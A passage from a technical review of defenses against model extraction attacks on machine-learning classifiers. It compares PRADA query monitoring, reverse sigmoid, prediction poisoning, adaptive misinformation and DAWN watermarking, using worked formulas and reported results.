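The basic result has held up in a newer test. Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *AI Model Extraction Attacks*, ran PRADA against a single attacker who sent 2,500 queries to a digit classifier, using δ = 0.90 and starting the test after 50 queries. PRADA raised no false alarms, but it flagged only 46.2% of the attack queries. It repeats its test after each query and withdraws the alarm if W climbs back above δ, so it can flag a stream at some points and not at others. This matters much more to a provider that refuses queries only while the alarm lasts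 than to one that blocks the account at the first alarm. When the researchers spread the same queries over 400 accounts, PRADA detected nothing.

### Who counted as an honest customer

The false-alarm rates depend on how Juuti and colleagues simulated honest use. Each simulated customer sent 6,000 images, drawn at random from one collection. For the digit model, the collections were MNIST itself, digits from the US Postal Service and images of random noise. For the traffic-sign model, they were GTSRB, Belgian traffic signs and random noise. Five customers drew from each collection, making 30 in all. The researchers cut each customer's stream into 120 chunks of 50 queries and counted each chunk in which PRADA raised at least one alert as a false alarm.

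Counting false alarms by chunk makes the rates look smaller than they would to a customer. A rate of 0.6% per chunk averages out to about 0.7 false alarms for every customer who sends 6,000 queries, though the alarms would probably cluster on a few customers. PRADA raised no false alarms on digits, but that test included only 15 customers. Even if PRADA would wrongly accuse 18% of honest customers, a sample of 15 would include none of them about one time in twenty. The 15 customers were also of just three types, and all of them sent images in random order.

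Real customers often send related images, so Juuti and colleagues also tested a harder case, a self-driving car that photographs the same road sign repeatedly as it approaches. They took 207 sequences of 30 photographs each, shuffled the order of the sequences, and sent them to the traffic-sign model. Within a sequence, each photograph is very close to the one before, while the first photograph of the next sign is far from all the earlier ones. The distances are therefore far from a normal distribution, for much the same reason as in an attack. Setting δ to 0.94 produced many false alarms for this customer, and the 0.1% in the table leaves it out.

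This seriously weakens the case for watching queries, because reading road signs for cars is the most obvious use for a model of this kind. Juuti and colleagues concluded that PRADA may not be reliable in every deployment, and that each provider must choose δ for its own model and use. They proposed a training period in which only honest customers have access. The provider then sets δ as high as it can without causing a false alarm. This works if later customers resemble the early ones. If a provider tuned δ on people uploading single photographs, PRADA would raise false alarms once a car manufacturer signed up.

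### What the provider must store

PRADA stores reference sets for every customer. After 6,000 queries from a customer who sent MNIST digits, it had stored 3,374 images, which took up 1.9 megabytes. For traffic sign images, which are larger and in colour, the reference sets took up 28 to 30 megabytes. Juuti and colleagues calculated that a few hundred simultaneous customers would need a few gigabytes, which is reasonable for a cloud server. At 30 megabytes each, a million customers would need 30 terabytes. The provider also has to keep customers' images, which a customer such as a hospital might not permit.

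The extraction monitor's coverage measure requires much less storage. It keeps two numbers for each feature in each leaf, however many queries arrive. For the IRS tree, with 318 leaves and 37 features, it keeps at most 23,532 numbers per customer, none of which is a complete record of a query.

### After the alarm

The simplest response is to block the customer. Juuti and colleagues thought this would work well for a model on a phone or other device with a single user, where the attacker cannot open a second account. On a cloud service, the attacker may be able to open another account and continue the attack with the answers already collected.

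The provider can also return wrong answers to a suspected attacker. Juuti and colleagues suggested returning the second or third most likely class, so that the attacker believes the query has crossed a decision boundary. *Fraternal Twins* tested random answers against the attack on decision trees. The attack's binary search kept finding boundaries that did not exist, and when the researchers stopped it after a million queries, it had recovered no more of the tree than under blocking. If the alarm is false, wrong answers are harsher than blocking, because a blocked customer will complain and the provider can look into it, while a customer who receives wrong answers without notice may act on them.

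Pal and colleagues built a later per-customer detector that sends alarms to the provider's security team for review before any penalty, with several thresholds for alarms of increasing severity. If the team decides the customer is honest, the provider can add that customer's queries to the examples of normal use and retrain the detector. Human review limits the harm of a false alarm to some staff time, but it also gives an attacker more time to send queries before anyone intervenes.

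Providers of language models face the same decisions, and researchers are still designing detectors for them. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) groups PRADA with methods that judge one account at a time and assume that an honest account contains only legitimate queries and an attacker's account contains the whole attack. The paper's own method is also meant for traffic that mixes extraction queries with ordinary requests, possibly from several users.

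## The case for misleading scores: reverse sigmoid, prediction poisoning and adaptive misinformation

An attacker can evade a monitor by spreading queries over enough accounts, and withholding scores deprives every customer of useful information. Another option is to keep returning scores to everyone but alter them to degrade any model trained on them. These changes may hardly matter to honest customers, who often look only at the top class, but matter a great deal to a copier who trains on every number.

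A provider can distort each answer without keeping a record of earlier queries, so an attacker gains nothing by opening more accounts. Three research groups built defenses of this kind in 2018 and 2019. They disagreed mainly over whether a provider may ever return the wrong label.

### Whether the top label may change

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, gave names to the two positions. An accuracy-preserving defense changes the scores but always leaves the same class on top, so the victim model is right exactly as often as before. Returning only the top label also counts as accuracy-preserving. An accuracy-constrained defense may change the top label, provided that the model's average accuracy stays at or above a floor T:

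E[Acc(f(x))] ≥ T

where f is the defended model and x ranges over inputs of the kind it was built for. The floor says nothing about other inputs, so a customer with unusual data has no such guarantee.

Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, wanted to keep the label unchanged because customers rely on it. They accepted that a copier could then ignore the scores and train on the labels. They aimed to force the copier to do this, since copying from labels took 4 to 64 times as many queries in their tests.

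Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, who also wrote *Knockoff Nets*, thought defenses that preserve accuracy were too weak. *Prediction Poisoning* (2019) reports that a copy trained on labels alone was often within one percentage point of a copy trained on full scores. If so, the provider has to sacrifice some accuracy to protect the model. Each percentage point lost means ten more wrong answers per thousand honest queries, and customers cannot tell which answers are wrong. Kariyappa and Qureshi agreed that the label must sometimes change, but they wanted to reserve the wrong answers for suspicious inputs.

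Keeping the label does not make a defense harmless. A provider could return 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 in place of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and the model's accuracy would be unchanged while its scores became useless. Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, therefore argued for judging every defense on a second measure as well, the distance between the true scores y and the returned scores ỹ:

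‖ỹ − y‖₁ = Σₖ |ỹₖ − yₖ|

The distance is 0 when the two are identical and 2 when they have nothing in common. In this example it is 1.28.

### How reverse sigmoid works

Lee and colleagues began by assuming that the copier already had a perfect copy, and asked which altered scores would give that copy the highest loss. The answer is to take as much as possible from the top class and give it to the least likely ones. Doing this in full would destroy the meaning of the scores, so they used a gentler formula built from the sigmoid function s(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) and its inverse, the logit s⁻¹(y) = ln(y/(1−y)). The provider computes a correction r for each score y and subtracts it:

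r(y) = β · (s(γ · s⁻¹(y)) − 1/2)

ŷ = α · (y − r(y))

where α rescales the results so that they sum to one. The parameter β sets the size of the correction, which is never more than β/2 in either direction. The parameter γ sets its shape. If γ is 1, the sigmoid and the logit cancel, and the formula moves every score towards one half in proportion to its distance from it. An attacker could easily reverse that. If γ is below 1, the correction changes very quickly near 0 and 1 and more slowly in between.

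The table shows an illustrative case with β = 1 and γ = 0.5, where the model gives its top class a probability close to 1.

| Class | True score y | s(γ · s⁻¹(y)) | Correction r | y − r | Returned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.99 | 0.909 | 0.409 | 0.581 | 0.39 |
| Dog | 0.01 | 0.091 | −0.409 | 0.419 | 0.28 |
| Fox | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

The top label is still "cat", but the returned scores rank "fox" above "dog", even though the victim model gave "fox" a probability of 0. A surrogate that matched the victim's true scores would also give "fox" a probability of 0 where the returned score is 0.33, so its loss would be infinite. Training therefore pulls the surrogate away from the true scores.

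### Why the attacker cannot simply reverse it

An attacker who knew β and γ still could not invert the formula, because different true scores can produce the same value. With the same settings, y − r starts at 0.5 for a true score of 0, falls to 0.35 at 0.11, rises to 0.65 at 0.89 and falls back to 0.5 at 1. A value of 0.42 could come from a true score of 0.01 or 0.33. With two candidates for each of K classes, each answer has up to 2^K possible combinations, or 1,024 for ten classes. The real number is smaller, because the true scores sum to one and only a few classes can have the larger of their two candidates.

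The same ambiguity affects honest customers. The shop in the earlier example, which checks every order with a fraud probability above 0.04, uses a two-class model. With these settings, an order with a true fraud probability of 0.01 would get a score of 0.42 and one with a probability of 0.30 would get 0.40, so no threshold could separate the orders worth checking from the rest.

The formula does not always preserve the top label either. Suppose a four-class model gives 0.48, 0.47, 0.05 and 0. The returned scores are about 0.267, 0.264, 0.198 and 0.272, so the class that originally scored 0 now ranks first. Lee and colleagues noted that the defense tends to preserve the label when one class dominates, which is not the case here.

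### What reverse sigmoid did to six models

Lee and colleagues tested the defense on five image datasets and one collection of film reviews. They set aside a third of the original training images before training the victim models and gave the attacker some of these, without labels. For the reviews, they split the test data instead. The attacker was in a stronger position than a Knockoff Nets attacker because its inputs came from the same datasets as the victims' training data. It sent 19,200 queries. The table shows the share of test inputs on which each model gave the same label as the original, undefended victim.

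| Dataset | Copy of the undefended model | Copy of the defended model | Defended model itself | Noise (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 93% | 68% | 99% | 3.27 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 95% | 70% | 99% | 1.72 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 82% | 40% | 85% | 1.26 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 48% | 2% | 100% | 2.30 |
| STL-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 62% | 37% | 99% | 2.20 |
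| IMDB (film reviews, 2 classes) | 84% | 60% | 100% | 0.48 |

Agreement fell by more than 20 percentage points on every dataset, but the researchers had chosen β and γ to produce such a drop. For each dataset, they searched for the values that kept the returned scores most similar to the originals while reducing the copy's accuracy by at least 20%. The experiment shows that such settings existed for all six datasets and how much they changed the scores. Two simpler kinds of noise did worse in the same search. A sine wave added to the scores gave no useful protection at any setting. Random noise that preserved the ranking of the classes cut the copy's agreement to 46% on CIFAR-10 but left it at 95% on Fashion-MNIST.

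The defense protected more accurate models better. Among four victim models trained on CIFAR-10, it lowered the accuracy of both the most accurate (75%) and the least accurate (24%) by 2 points. The copy of the most accurate model was 37 points less accurate than the defended original, while the copy of the least accurate was only one point less accurate. A weak model is rarely confident, so the formula distorts its scores less.

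The last column measures how much the scores changed, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the returned scores and the true ones. It is zero when they are identical. A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits. Customers may find the mean absolute error easier to interpret. Lee and colleagues reported that it was below 0.2 per class for most datasets, which sounds small. But the total distance between two sets of scores cannot exceed 2, so with ten classes the average cannot exceed 0.2. On MNIST it was 0.17, or 85% of the maximum. (Their figure for CIFAR-10, 0.48, is above the maximum, so it must be a mistake or use another scale.)

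Orekondy and colleagues also found that reverse sigmoid returned nearly flat scores. On MNIST, with the distance set to 1.0, the scores had an average entropy of 3.02 bits, compared with 3.32 bits for ten equally likely classes. A customer would get the right digit but almost no information about the model's confidence.

### Turning the gradient: prediction poisoning

Lee and colleagues tried to raise the loss of a finished copy. Orekondy and colleagues aimed at the process of training. A surrogate model learns in small steps, and at each step the training algorithm computes the gradient to find which change in the parameters would lower the loss fastest. With the cross-entropy loss, the step for an input x is in the direction

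Gᵀy = Σₖ yₖ ∇ ln F(x)ₖ

where F is the surrogate model and ∇ ln F(x)ₖ is the direction in which its parameters should move to make class k more likely. The matrix G has one such direction in each row. The step is therefore a weighted sum of one direction per class, and the provider supplies the weights, because they are the scores y.

The defense, which the researchers call MAD (for maximizing angular deviation), looks for scores ỹ that turn this step as far as possible from its true direction. It maximises

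‖ Gᵀỹ/‖Gᵀỹ‖ − Gᵀy/‖Gᵀy‖ ‖² = 2(1 − cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the poisoned step and the true one. The value is 0 if both point the same way and 4 if they point in opposite directions. The returned scores must be valid probabilities, and their distance from the true ones must not exceed a limit ε, which the provider sets. A variant called MAD-argmax adds the condition that the top label stays the same.

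This is easier to picture with a surrogate that has only two parameters, because each step can be drawn as an arrow. Suppose the arrow for "cat" is (2, 0), pointing right, the arrow for "dog" is (−1, 1), pointing up and left, and the arrow for "fox" is (−1, −1), pointing down and left. The victim gives a photograph scores of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 for these classes, so the true step is (1.40, 0.10), almost directly right.

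The provider first considers what would happen if it gave one class the entire probability. "Cat" alone would turn the step by 4 degrees, "dog" by 131 and "fox" by 139. It picks "fox" and mixes it with the true scores until it reaches the distance limit:

ỹ = (1 − α)y + αy*

where y* gives "fox" a probability of 1. Trying only these extremes is a shortcut that the researchers took because ordinary optimisation kept settling on poor solutions.

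| Distance limit ε | Returned scores (cat, dog, fox) | Step | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | (1.40, 0.10) | 0° |
| 0.5 | 0.59, 0.11, 0.30 | (0.77, −0.19) | 18° |
| 1.0 | 0.38, 0.07, 0.55 | (0.14, −0.48) | 78° |
| 1.0, top label kept | 0.50, 0, 0.50 | (0.50, −0.50) | 49° |

Doubling the limit from 0.5 to 1.0 turns the step more than four times as far, but it changes the top label to "fox". MAD-argmax can go only as far as a tie between "cat" and "fox", which the provider must break in favour of "cat", and this reduces the turn by more than a third.

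### A stand-in for the attacker's model

The provider cannot compute G, because it depends on the parameters of a surrogate model that only the attacker has. Orekondy and colleagues instead computed it on their own stand-in network. They compared stand-ins trained to about 25%, 50% and 75% accuracy with an untrained one that had random parameters, and the untrained network gave the best protection. They guessed that a network with a high loss produces more useful gradients. The stand-in's architecture mattered little. A VGG16 stand-in also worked against attackers who used two other standard architectures.

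The gradient information contributes to the defense. Moving the scores towards a randomly chosen class instead gave poor protection, and ignoring the network and maximising the angle between the lists of scores themselves was only slightly better.

They also measured how far the steps turned when an attacker copied a CIFAR-10 model and the provider knew the attacker's parameters. With limits just below 1, at which the victim's accuracy stayed within 10% of its original level, the average turn was 24.9 degrees. A single step at that angle makes 91% of the progress of a true step of the same length, since the cosine of 24.9 degrees is 0.91. The copy therefore still learns, but more slowly and less well. The average turn passed a right angle only at the maximum limit of 2, where the provider can return anything. It was 114.7 degrees at that limit, or 76.5 degrees when the provider used a stand-in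 for the attacker's parameters.

### What prediction poisoning did to the copies

Orekondy and colleagues defended six image classifiers against Knockoff Nets and three versions of the Jacobian-based attack, each with 50,000 queries. Knockoff Nets was the strongest attack throughout. Without a defense, its copies reached 99.1% accuracy on MNIST, 69.2% on Fashion-MNIST, 78.7% on CIFAR-10, 51.9% on CIFAR-100, 65.1% on CUB200 (200 species of birds) and 74.6% on Caltech256 (256 kinds of objects).

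The table shows the defense's effect where the researchers reported exact figures, along with later measurements by Mazeika and colleagues, who used different networks. Knockoff Nets attackers made all the copies using photographs or characters unrelated to the victim's task.

| Victim | Measured by | Accuracy the victim gave up | Copy's accuracy, undefended | Copy's accuracy, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
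| MNIST | Orekondy and colleagues | under 1 point | 99.1% | 69.8% |
| CUB200 | Orekondy and colleagues | 2 points | 65.1% | 41.9% |
| CUB200 | Mazeika and colleagues | 2 points | 58.7% | 42.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Mazeika and colleagues | 2 points | 55.5% | 46.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mazeika and colleagues | 2 points | 89.8% | 82.0% |

The two teams got similar results on bird images. The defense was much less effective on CIFAR-10, where a copy with 82% accuracy may still be useful. Orekondy and colleagues also claimed that the defense could multiply a copier's error rate by up to 85. Factors this large are easy to reach when the undefended copy makes almost no mistakes. On MNIST, for example, the fall in accuracy from 99.1% to 69.8% is a 34-fold increase in errors.

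Against one of the Jacobian-based attacks on MNIST, MAD reduced the copy's accuracy from 87.3% to 35.7%, again lowering the victim's by less than one point. The researchers estimated that the defense made attackers' queries less efficient by one or two orders of magnitude. To bring the MNIST copy's accuracy below 80%, MAD had to change the scores by a distance of 0.95, compared with about 1.5 for reverse sigmoid.

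These comparisons assume that the copier trains on the scores. An attacker who kept only the top label largely removed the effect of MAD-argmax and reverse sigmoid, but the full version of MAD, which can change that label, still lowered the CIFAR-10 copy's accuracy by nine points. Orekondy and colleagues concluded that the provider should be willing to change labels.

### Wrong answers for unfamiliar inputs: adaptive misinformation

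MAD treats every query as a possible theft, so honest customers get altered scores too. Kariyappa and Qureshi noticed that existing attacks sent many out-of-distribution inputs because the attackers didn't have enough in-distribution data. Their defense, adaptive misinformation, aims to give normal answers to in-distribution inputs and wrong answers to the rest.

The detector treats an input as familiar if the victim model's highest score, y_max, is above a threshold τ, and as out-of-distribution otherwise. In tests on a CIFAR-10 model, most ordinary test images had high top scores, while queries from Knockoff Nets and the Jacobian-based attack had lower ones. To widen this gap, the researchers also trained the victim model to give every class the same probability on an extra set of unrelated images. For a flower-recognition model, the extra images were of indoor scenes. The Knockoff Nets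 attacker later used ImageNet pictures, so the detector had to work on images that were not used in training.

The wrong answers come from a second network, the misinformation model f̂. The provider trains it on the same data as the victim, but with a loss that rewards it for avoiding the correct class y:

L = −ln(1 − f̂(x)_y)

If the misinformation model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, its loss is 2.30, and if it gives 0.05, its loss is 0.05. The returned scores are a mixture of the two models' outputs:

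y′ = (1 − α) · f(x) + α · f̂(x), with α = 1/(1 + e^(ν(y_max − τ)))

Kariyappa and Qureshi set ν to 1,000, so nearly every customer gets the output of one model or the other instead of a mixture. With a threshold of 0.80, α is 0.00005 for a top score of 0.81 and 0.99995 for a top score of 0.79.

If a copier sends a photograph of a car to the cat, dog and fox classifier, the top score might be 0.45, so the answer would come from the misinformation model. But the honest customer whose photograph scored 0.51 for "cat" and 0.47 for "dog" would also fall below the threshold, because the detector cannot distinguish an unfamiliar input from a familiar one that is hard to classify. Honest customers are therefore most likely to get wrong answers in doubtful cases, when they most need the scores.

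### How much accuracy the threshold costs

Raising τ catches more of the copier's queries and also more of the honest ones. One sentence in the original preprint reverses this, but the formula is clear. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021), a paper on a later attack, reports that a CIFAR-10 victim's accuracy fell from 91.56% without a defense to 91.23%, 89.10% and then 85.14% as the threshold rose.

Kariyappa and Qureshi reported that their defense, adaptive misinformation, could lower a copy's accuracy by up to 40% while lowering accuracy for honest users by less than half a point. Their most striking comparison with prediction poisoning was on Flowers-17, which contains photographs of 17 kinds of flowers. The victim's accuracy was about 91% under either defense, but the Knockoff Nets copy reached 63.6% under prediction poisoning and only 14.3% under adaptive misinformation. Random guessing would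 give about 6%. Without a defense, the victim's accuracy was 98.2%, so honest users lost about seven points, well above the one or two points that Orekondy and colleagues had in mind.

The researchers also found a weakness in prediction poisoning. As they increased the distortion, the victim's accuracy fell to zero, but on MNIST and Flowers-17 the copy's accuracy stayed close to 50%. The poisoned scores are a mixture that includes the true ones, so a wrong class can score highest while the right class keeps a large share of the probability. Customers who read the label then get a wrong answer, while a copier who trains on all the scores still learns something. The misinformation model's output is not such a mixture. On MNIST, with both victims at 92% accuracy, its answers to the copier were further from the true scores than the poisoned ones were.

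Adaptive misinformation had a smaller advantage against the Jacobian-based attack. When the attacker trained on labels alone, it performed about as well as prediction poisoning or slightly better.

### What each defense assumes about the attacker

Reverse sigmoid assumes that the copier will train on the scores. Prediction poisoning assumes that the copier learns through gradient steps and that the defender's stand-in model has gradients similar to those of the copier's model. Neither defense assumes anything about the copier's inputs. Adaptive misinformation assumes that the copier cannot get enough inputs like the victim's training data, which is plausible for medical scans but much less so for photographs of birds.

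Mazeika and colleagues tested that last assumption, allowing each defense to lower the victim's accuracy by one point. When the attacker queried a bird classifier with pictures of assorted objects, adaptive misinformation raised the copy's error rate from 41.3% to 64.7%. With pictures of birds, the rate rose only from 40.3% to 53.8%. Prediction poisoning raised it by 14.1 points with assorted objects and 9.3 points with birds, so adaptive misinformation was the better of the two with both kinds of query. On CIFAR-10, adaptive misinformation was the weaker one, and with suitable queries it added only 1.4 points to the copy's error. Mazeika and colleagues were promoting a rival defense, but on the bird classifier adaptive misinformation beat it by 6.8 points when the attacker sent assorted objects and trailed it by only 0.3 points when the attacker sent pictures of birds.

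*Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, which also proposes a competing defense, compares all three under the same conditions. Each defense could lower the victim's accuracy by at most one point and change the scores by a distance of at most 0.9. The attacker used Knockoff Nets with 50,000 queries. The table gives the copy's error rate, so higher figures mean better protection.

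| Victim | Undefended | Reverse sigmoid | Prediction poisoning | Adaptive misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 18.0% | 19.2% | 21.5% | 19.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.9% | 64.2% | 60.3% | 59.8% |
| House numbers | 30.9% | 51.1% | 40.4% | 58.3% |
| Traffic signs | 7.2% | 14.2% | 14.8% | 12.0% |
| Birds (CUB200) | 61.1% | 83.8% | 77.1% | 88.9% |

None of the three defenses is best on every dataset. Adaptive misinformation does best on house numbers and birds, where the attacker's photographs had little to do with the victim's task. But it came last on traffic signs, where the attacker also used unrelated photographs, so the type of query does not explain everything. On CIFAR-10, none of the defenses added more than four points to the copy's error. The limits on distortion are part of the reason, and a provider that distorts every answer can hardly avoid them. *D-ADD* points out that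 such a defense has to stay weak enough to spare honest customers, which is why its own, later design first tries to detect malicious queries.

### What each defense costs to run

Reverse sigmoid is a formula applied to scores that the victim model has already computed, so it takes almost no time. Providers can add it to a finished model without retraining. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that a CIFAR-10 model answered in 0.10 milliseconds with or without it.

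Adaptive misinformation runs a second network for each query. Kariyappa and Qureshi estimate that the total computation is less than twice that of an undefended model, and they report a time of 0.14 milliseconds. The provider also has to train the misinformation model, and should retrain the victim model with unrelated images to get the full benefit of the detector.

Prediction poisoning needs no retraining, but it is by far the slowest of the three defenses. Computing each row of G takes a separate backward pass (the calculation that produces a gradient) through the stand-in network, so the time per query grows with the number of classes. Orekondy and colleagues measured 8.6 milliseconds per query for CIFAR-10, 69 for CIFAR-100, 447 for CUB200 and 816 for Caltech256, compared with 5 milliseconds or less without the defense. The later timings, on other hardware and networks, were 58 milliseconds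 for CIFAR-10, 499 for CIFAR-100 and 121 for CUB200. Generating all the answers for the attack on the bird classifier took 80 watt-hours, compared with less than 1 for each of the other two defenses.

A delay of half a second may be acceptable when a customer uploads one photograph, but not when a car is reading road signs. The delay would be far too long for language models, because every token in the vocabulary counts as a class. The Caltech256 timings work out at about 3 milliseconds per class, and at that rate a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would take more than two and a half minutes for each token of the answer. Mazeika and colleagues later found a way to steer the copier's gradient without computing G in full, using about three extra forward passes (ordinary runs of the stand-in network) regardless of the number of classes.

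## The case for marking the answers: DAWN and entangled watermarks

Rounded scores, query monitors and misleading scores all aim to stop an attacker from copying a model or to spoil the copy. In *DAWN*, Szyller, Atli and colleagues (2019) doubted that any general defense could do this. They assumed that the attacker would end up with a working copy, and asked how the owner could prove where it came from. An owner with proof can go to court, and a competitor who expects that may decide not to copy the model.

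The argument covers only copies that the owner can query, so Szyller and colleagues considered only attackers who offer the copy to others through an API. A customer who copies a model to avoid its fees can keep the copy private, and so can an attacker who needs it only to craft adversarial examples.

### Why earlier watermarks do not carry over

Owners already had ways to mark models that they gave to customers. According to *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Heng and colleagues, 2025), the first scheme hid a pattern in a network's parameters, which the owner could check only by inspecting them. Yossi Adi and colleagues instead used a backdoor, a wrong response to particular inputs that the model is deliberately trained to give. The owner trained the model on its normal data and a trigger set of randomly labeled abstract images unrelated to its task. Anyone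 holding the trigger set can then test a suspect model through its API, because an independent model is unlikely to give those labels.

This works when a thief takes the model itself. A surrogate, however, has none of the victim's parameters and learns only from the answers to the copier's queries, and someone copying a traffic-sign model has no reason to send abstract images.

Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, showed the problem in a network small enough to write down. It takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and should answer 1 if their sum exceeds 1, and 0 otherwise. The owner's mark is that it also answers 1 whenever x₂ is −1, a value that never occurs in real data. The network answers 1 if the following quantity is positive:

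R(x₁) + 2·R(x₂) − R(x₂ + 2) + 1

where R(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. For ordinary inputs this equals x₁ + x₂ − 1, as it should. A copy trained on the victim's answers to ordinary inputs came out as

0.96·R(x₁) + 1.08·R(x₂) − 1

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Victim | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.6 | 0.40, answers 1 | 0.42, answers 1 |
| 0.3, 0.4 | −0.30, answers 0 | −0.28, answers 0 |
| 0.8, −1 (marked) | 0.80, answers 1 | −0.23, answers 0 |

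The copy performs the victim's task but has lost the watermark. In the victim, the term R(x₂ + 2) carries the watermark and is also active for every ordinary input, so sharing a neuron with the real task was not enough to preserve the watermark. Many different sets of weights give the right answers on ordinary inputs, and the copier's training found one that does not include the watermark.

Larger networks tend to separate the ordinary task from the watermark further. Jia and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 32 hidden neurons, marking some digits with a small white square in the corner and a false label. Marked digits activated fewer neurons than ordinary digits did, and different ones. When the researchers trained a bigger digit classifier with the same kind of watermark and then copied it, the original gave the false label to 99.98% of marked images and the copy to 0.31%.

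The result has held up. Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*, put 50 synthetic triggers into conventional neural networks and into lightweight classifiers that represent each class by one long vector. Most of these victim models reproduced nearly all 50 trigger labels. Surrogates trained from scratch on the victims' labels kept much of the accuracy, but no type of model passed on a mark that the owner could verify. *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) had already reported that an attacker could remove such marks completely, even with only black-box access to the model.

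Whether a watermark survives also depends on the attacker's queries. *T2S* (2026) compared five kinds of watermark, and all survived in more than 70% of cases against DFME, which generates artificial queries. Against a Knockoff Nets attacker who received only labels, two of the five survived in less than 11% of cases. Artificial queries may fall in the regions where an owner hides triggers, while the natural photographs used by Knockoff Nets rarely would.

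### How DAWN falsifies an answer

Szyller and colleagues avoided the problem by putting the mark in answers that the copier has asked for. The copier then trains the mark into the surrogate. DAWN, short for Dynamic Adversarial Watermarking of Neural Networks, sits in front of the prediction API, so the owner does not have to retrain the victim. It makes no attempt to tell attackers from honest customers, and gives everyone the same small share r of false answers. For each input it does the following:

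1. It computes a keyed hash, a function that turns the input and a secret key into 256 bits. The bits look random to anyone without the key, but the same input always produces the same bits.
2. It reads the first 128 bits as a number. If the number is below r × 2^128, the answer will be false. With r = 0.001, this happens for about one input in a thousand.
3. For those inputs, it uses the other 128 bits as the key for a shuffle that reassigns the victim's highest scores among the classes.

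The photograph that scored 0.51 for "cat", 0.47 for "dog" and 0.02 for "fox" might come back with 0.02 for "cat", 0.51 for "dog" and 0.47 for "fox". Since the top label is now wrong, a copier who throws away the scores still records the mark. A random shuffle of three scores leaves the highest one in place a third of the time, and the owner cannot use those answers as triggers because the top label has not changed.

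A copier might benefit from sending several slightly altered versions of a photograph and discarding the photograph if the answers disagree, because changing a single pixel gives a completely different hash. Sending the same photograph again does not help, because the hash and therefore the answer stay the same.

To prevent this, DAWN can hash a summary of the input. It makes the summary by turning each of the victim's activations at a middle layer into a 1 or a 0, depending on whether it lies above its median for the training images. Near-identical photographs should get the same summary and so the same decision. Szyller and colleagues tested this mapping on 10,000 digits, of which 121 were triggers, with ten altered versions of each. At least 85% of the queries made from triggers kept both the victim's label and the summary after small alterations, and 74% did after the largest. They tried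 the mapping only on digits, and for simplicity hashed the raw input in their main experiments. *DynaMarks* (Chakraborty, Xing and colleagues, 2022) still listed attacks with several similar images among DAWN's weaknesses.

### Registering the mark and calling the judge

Clients send different inputs, so each gets a different trigger set. The provider records each set, and a match identifies both the stolen model and the account that collected the answers. Attackers can complicate this by spreading queries over several accounts.

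An owner could cheat by querying a rival's model, noting where its answers differ from their own model's, and presenting those answers as a mark. DAWN therefore requires the owner to commit to each trigger set in advance by publishing a hash of the triggers and their false labels, along with a hash of the victim model, on a time-stamped public board. The hashes do not reveal the triggers, labels or model, but the owner cannot change any of these later without changing the hashes.

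When the owner suspects a model, a judge whom both sides trust receives the victim and the trigger set in confidence. The judge could also be a program running on protected hardware. The check has four steps:

1. Hash the trigger set and find the matching entry on the public board.
2. Hash the victim and confirm that the entry refers to it, and that the owner registered the model before the triggers.
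3. Send the triggers to the suspect model's API and count how many of the false labels recur.
4. Send the triggers to the victim without DAWN and confirm that its true answer differs from the false label every time.

The accused can contest the verdict by handing over their own model. If they published its hash before the owner published the victim model's hash, the judge treats the accused's model as an original.

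### How many triggers a claim needs

An unrelated model will match some false labels by luck. Szyller and colleagues assumed that it matches each one with probability 1/m, where m is the number of classes. If the judge accepts a claim with up to a share e of mismatches among T triggers, the probability that an unrelated model passes is

P = Σᵢ C(T, i) · ((m−1)/m)^i · (1/m)^(T−i)

where i, the number of mismatches, runs from 0 to e × T, rounded down, and C(T, i) is the number of ways to choose i triggers out of T. The assumption is probably cautious. An accurate unrelated model usually gives the right label, and when the victim is right too, the false label is a different one.

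DAWN requires the chance of a false match to be below 2^−64, or about 5.4 × 10^−20, and assumes an API with a million clients. The judge might have to test the suspect model against all million trigger sets, and each test could produce a false match by chance, so the limit for a single set has to be a million times lower, at 5.4 × 10^−26.

DAWN sets e at 0.5, so a claim succeeds if at least half the false labels recur. For a ten-class model, it uses 109 triggers. An unrelated model would match about 11 of these by luck and needs 55 to pass. The formula puts the probability P of this happening at about 1.9 × 10^−26, which is under the limit. With a single client, about 80 triggers would have been enough. A million clients raise the number by only about a third, because P falls by nearly two thirds with every two triggers added.

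The rate of false answers follows from the number of queries that a copier needs. For a large CIFAR-10 model the researchers took this to be 100,000, so

r = 109 / 100,000 = 0.109%

(The paper's formula inverts this ratio, but the rates it reports are correct.) An honest customer who sends 10,000 photographs would get about 11 false answers.

If the provider overestimates how many queries a copier needs, the trigger set will be smaller than planned. A copier who got a usable model from 50,000 queries would have collected only about 55 triggers. Even then, by the same formula, the probability that any of a million such sets would match an unrelated model by chance is about one in 40 million.

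DAWN needs fewer triggers when a model has more classes, because chance matches are rarer. It needed 47 triggers for a model with 43 classes and 27 for one with 256. It has to mark a larger share of answers when an attacker can copy the model with fewer queries. A digit model that could be copied with 25,600 queries needed a rate of 0.426%, the highest of the six.

### What DAWN did to six copies

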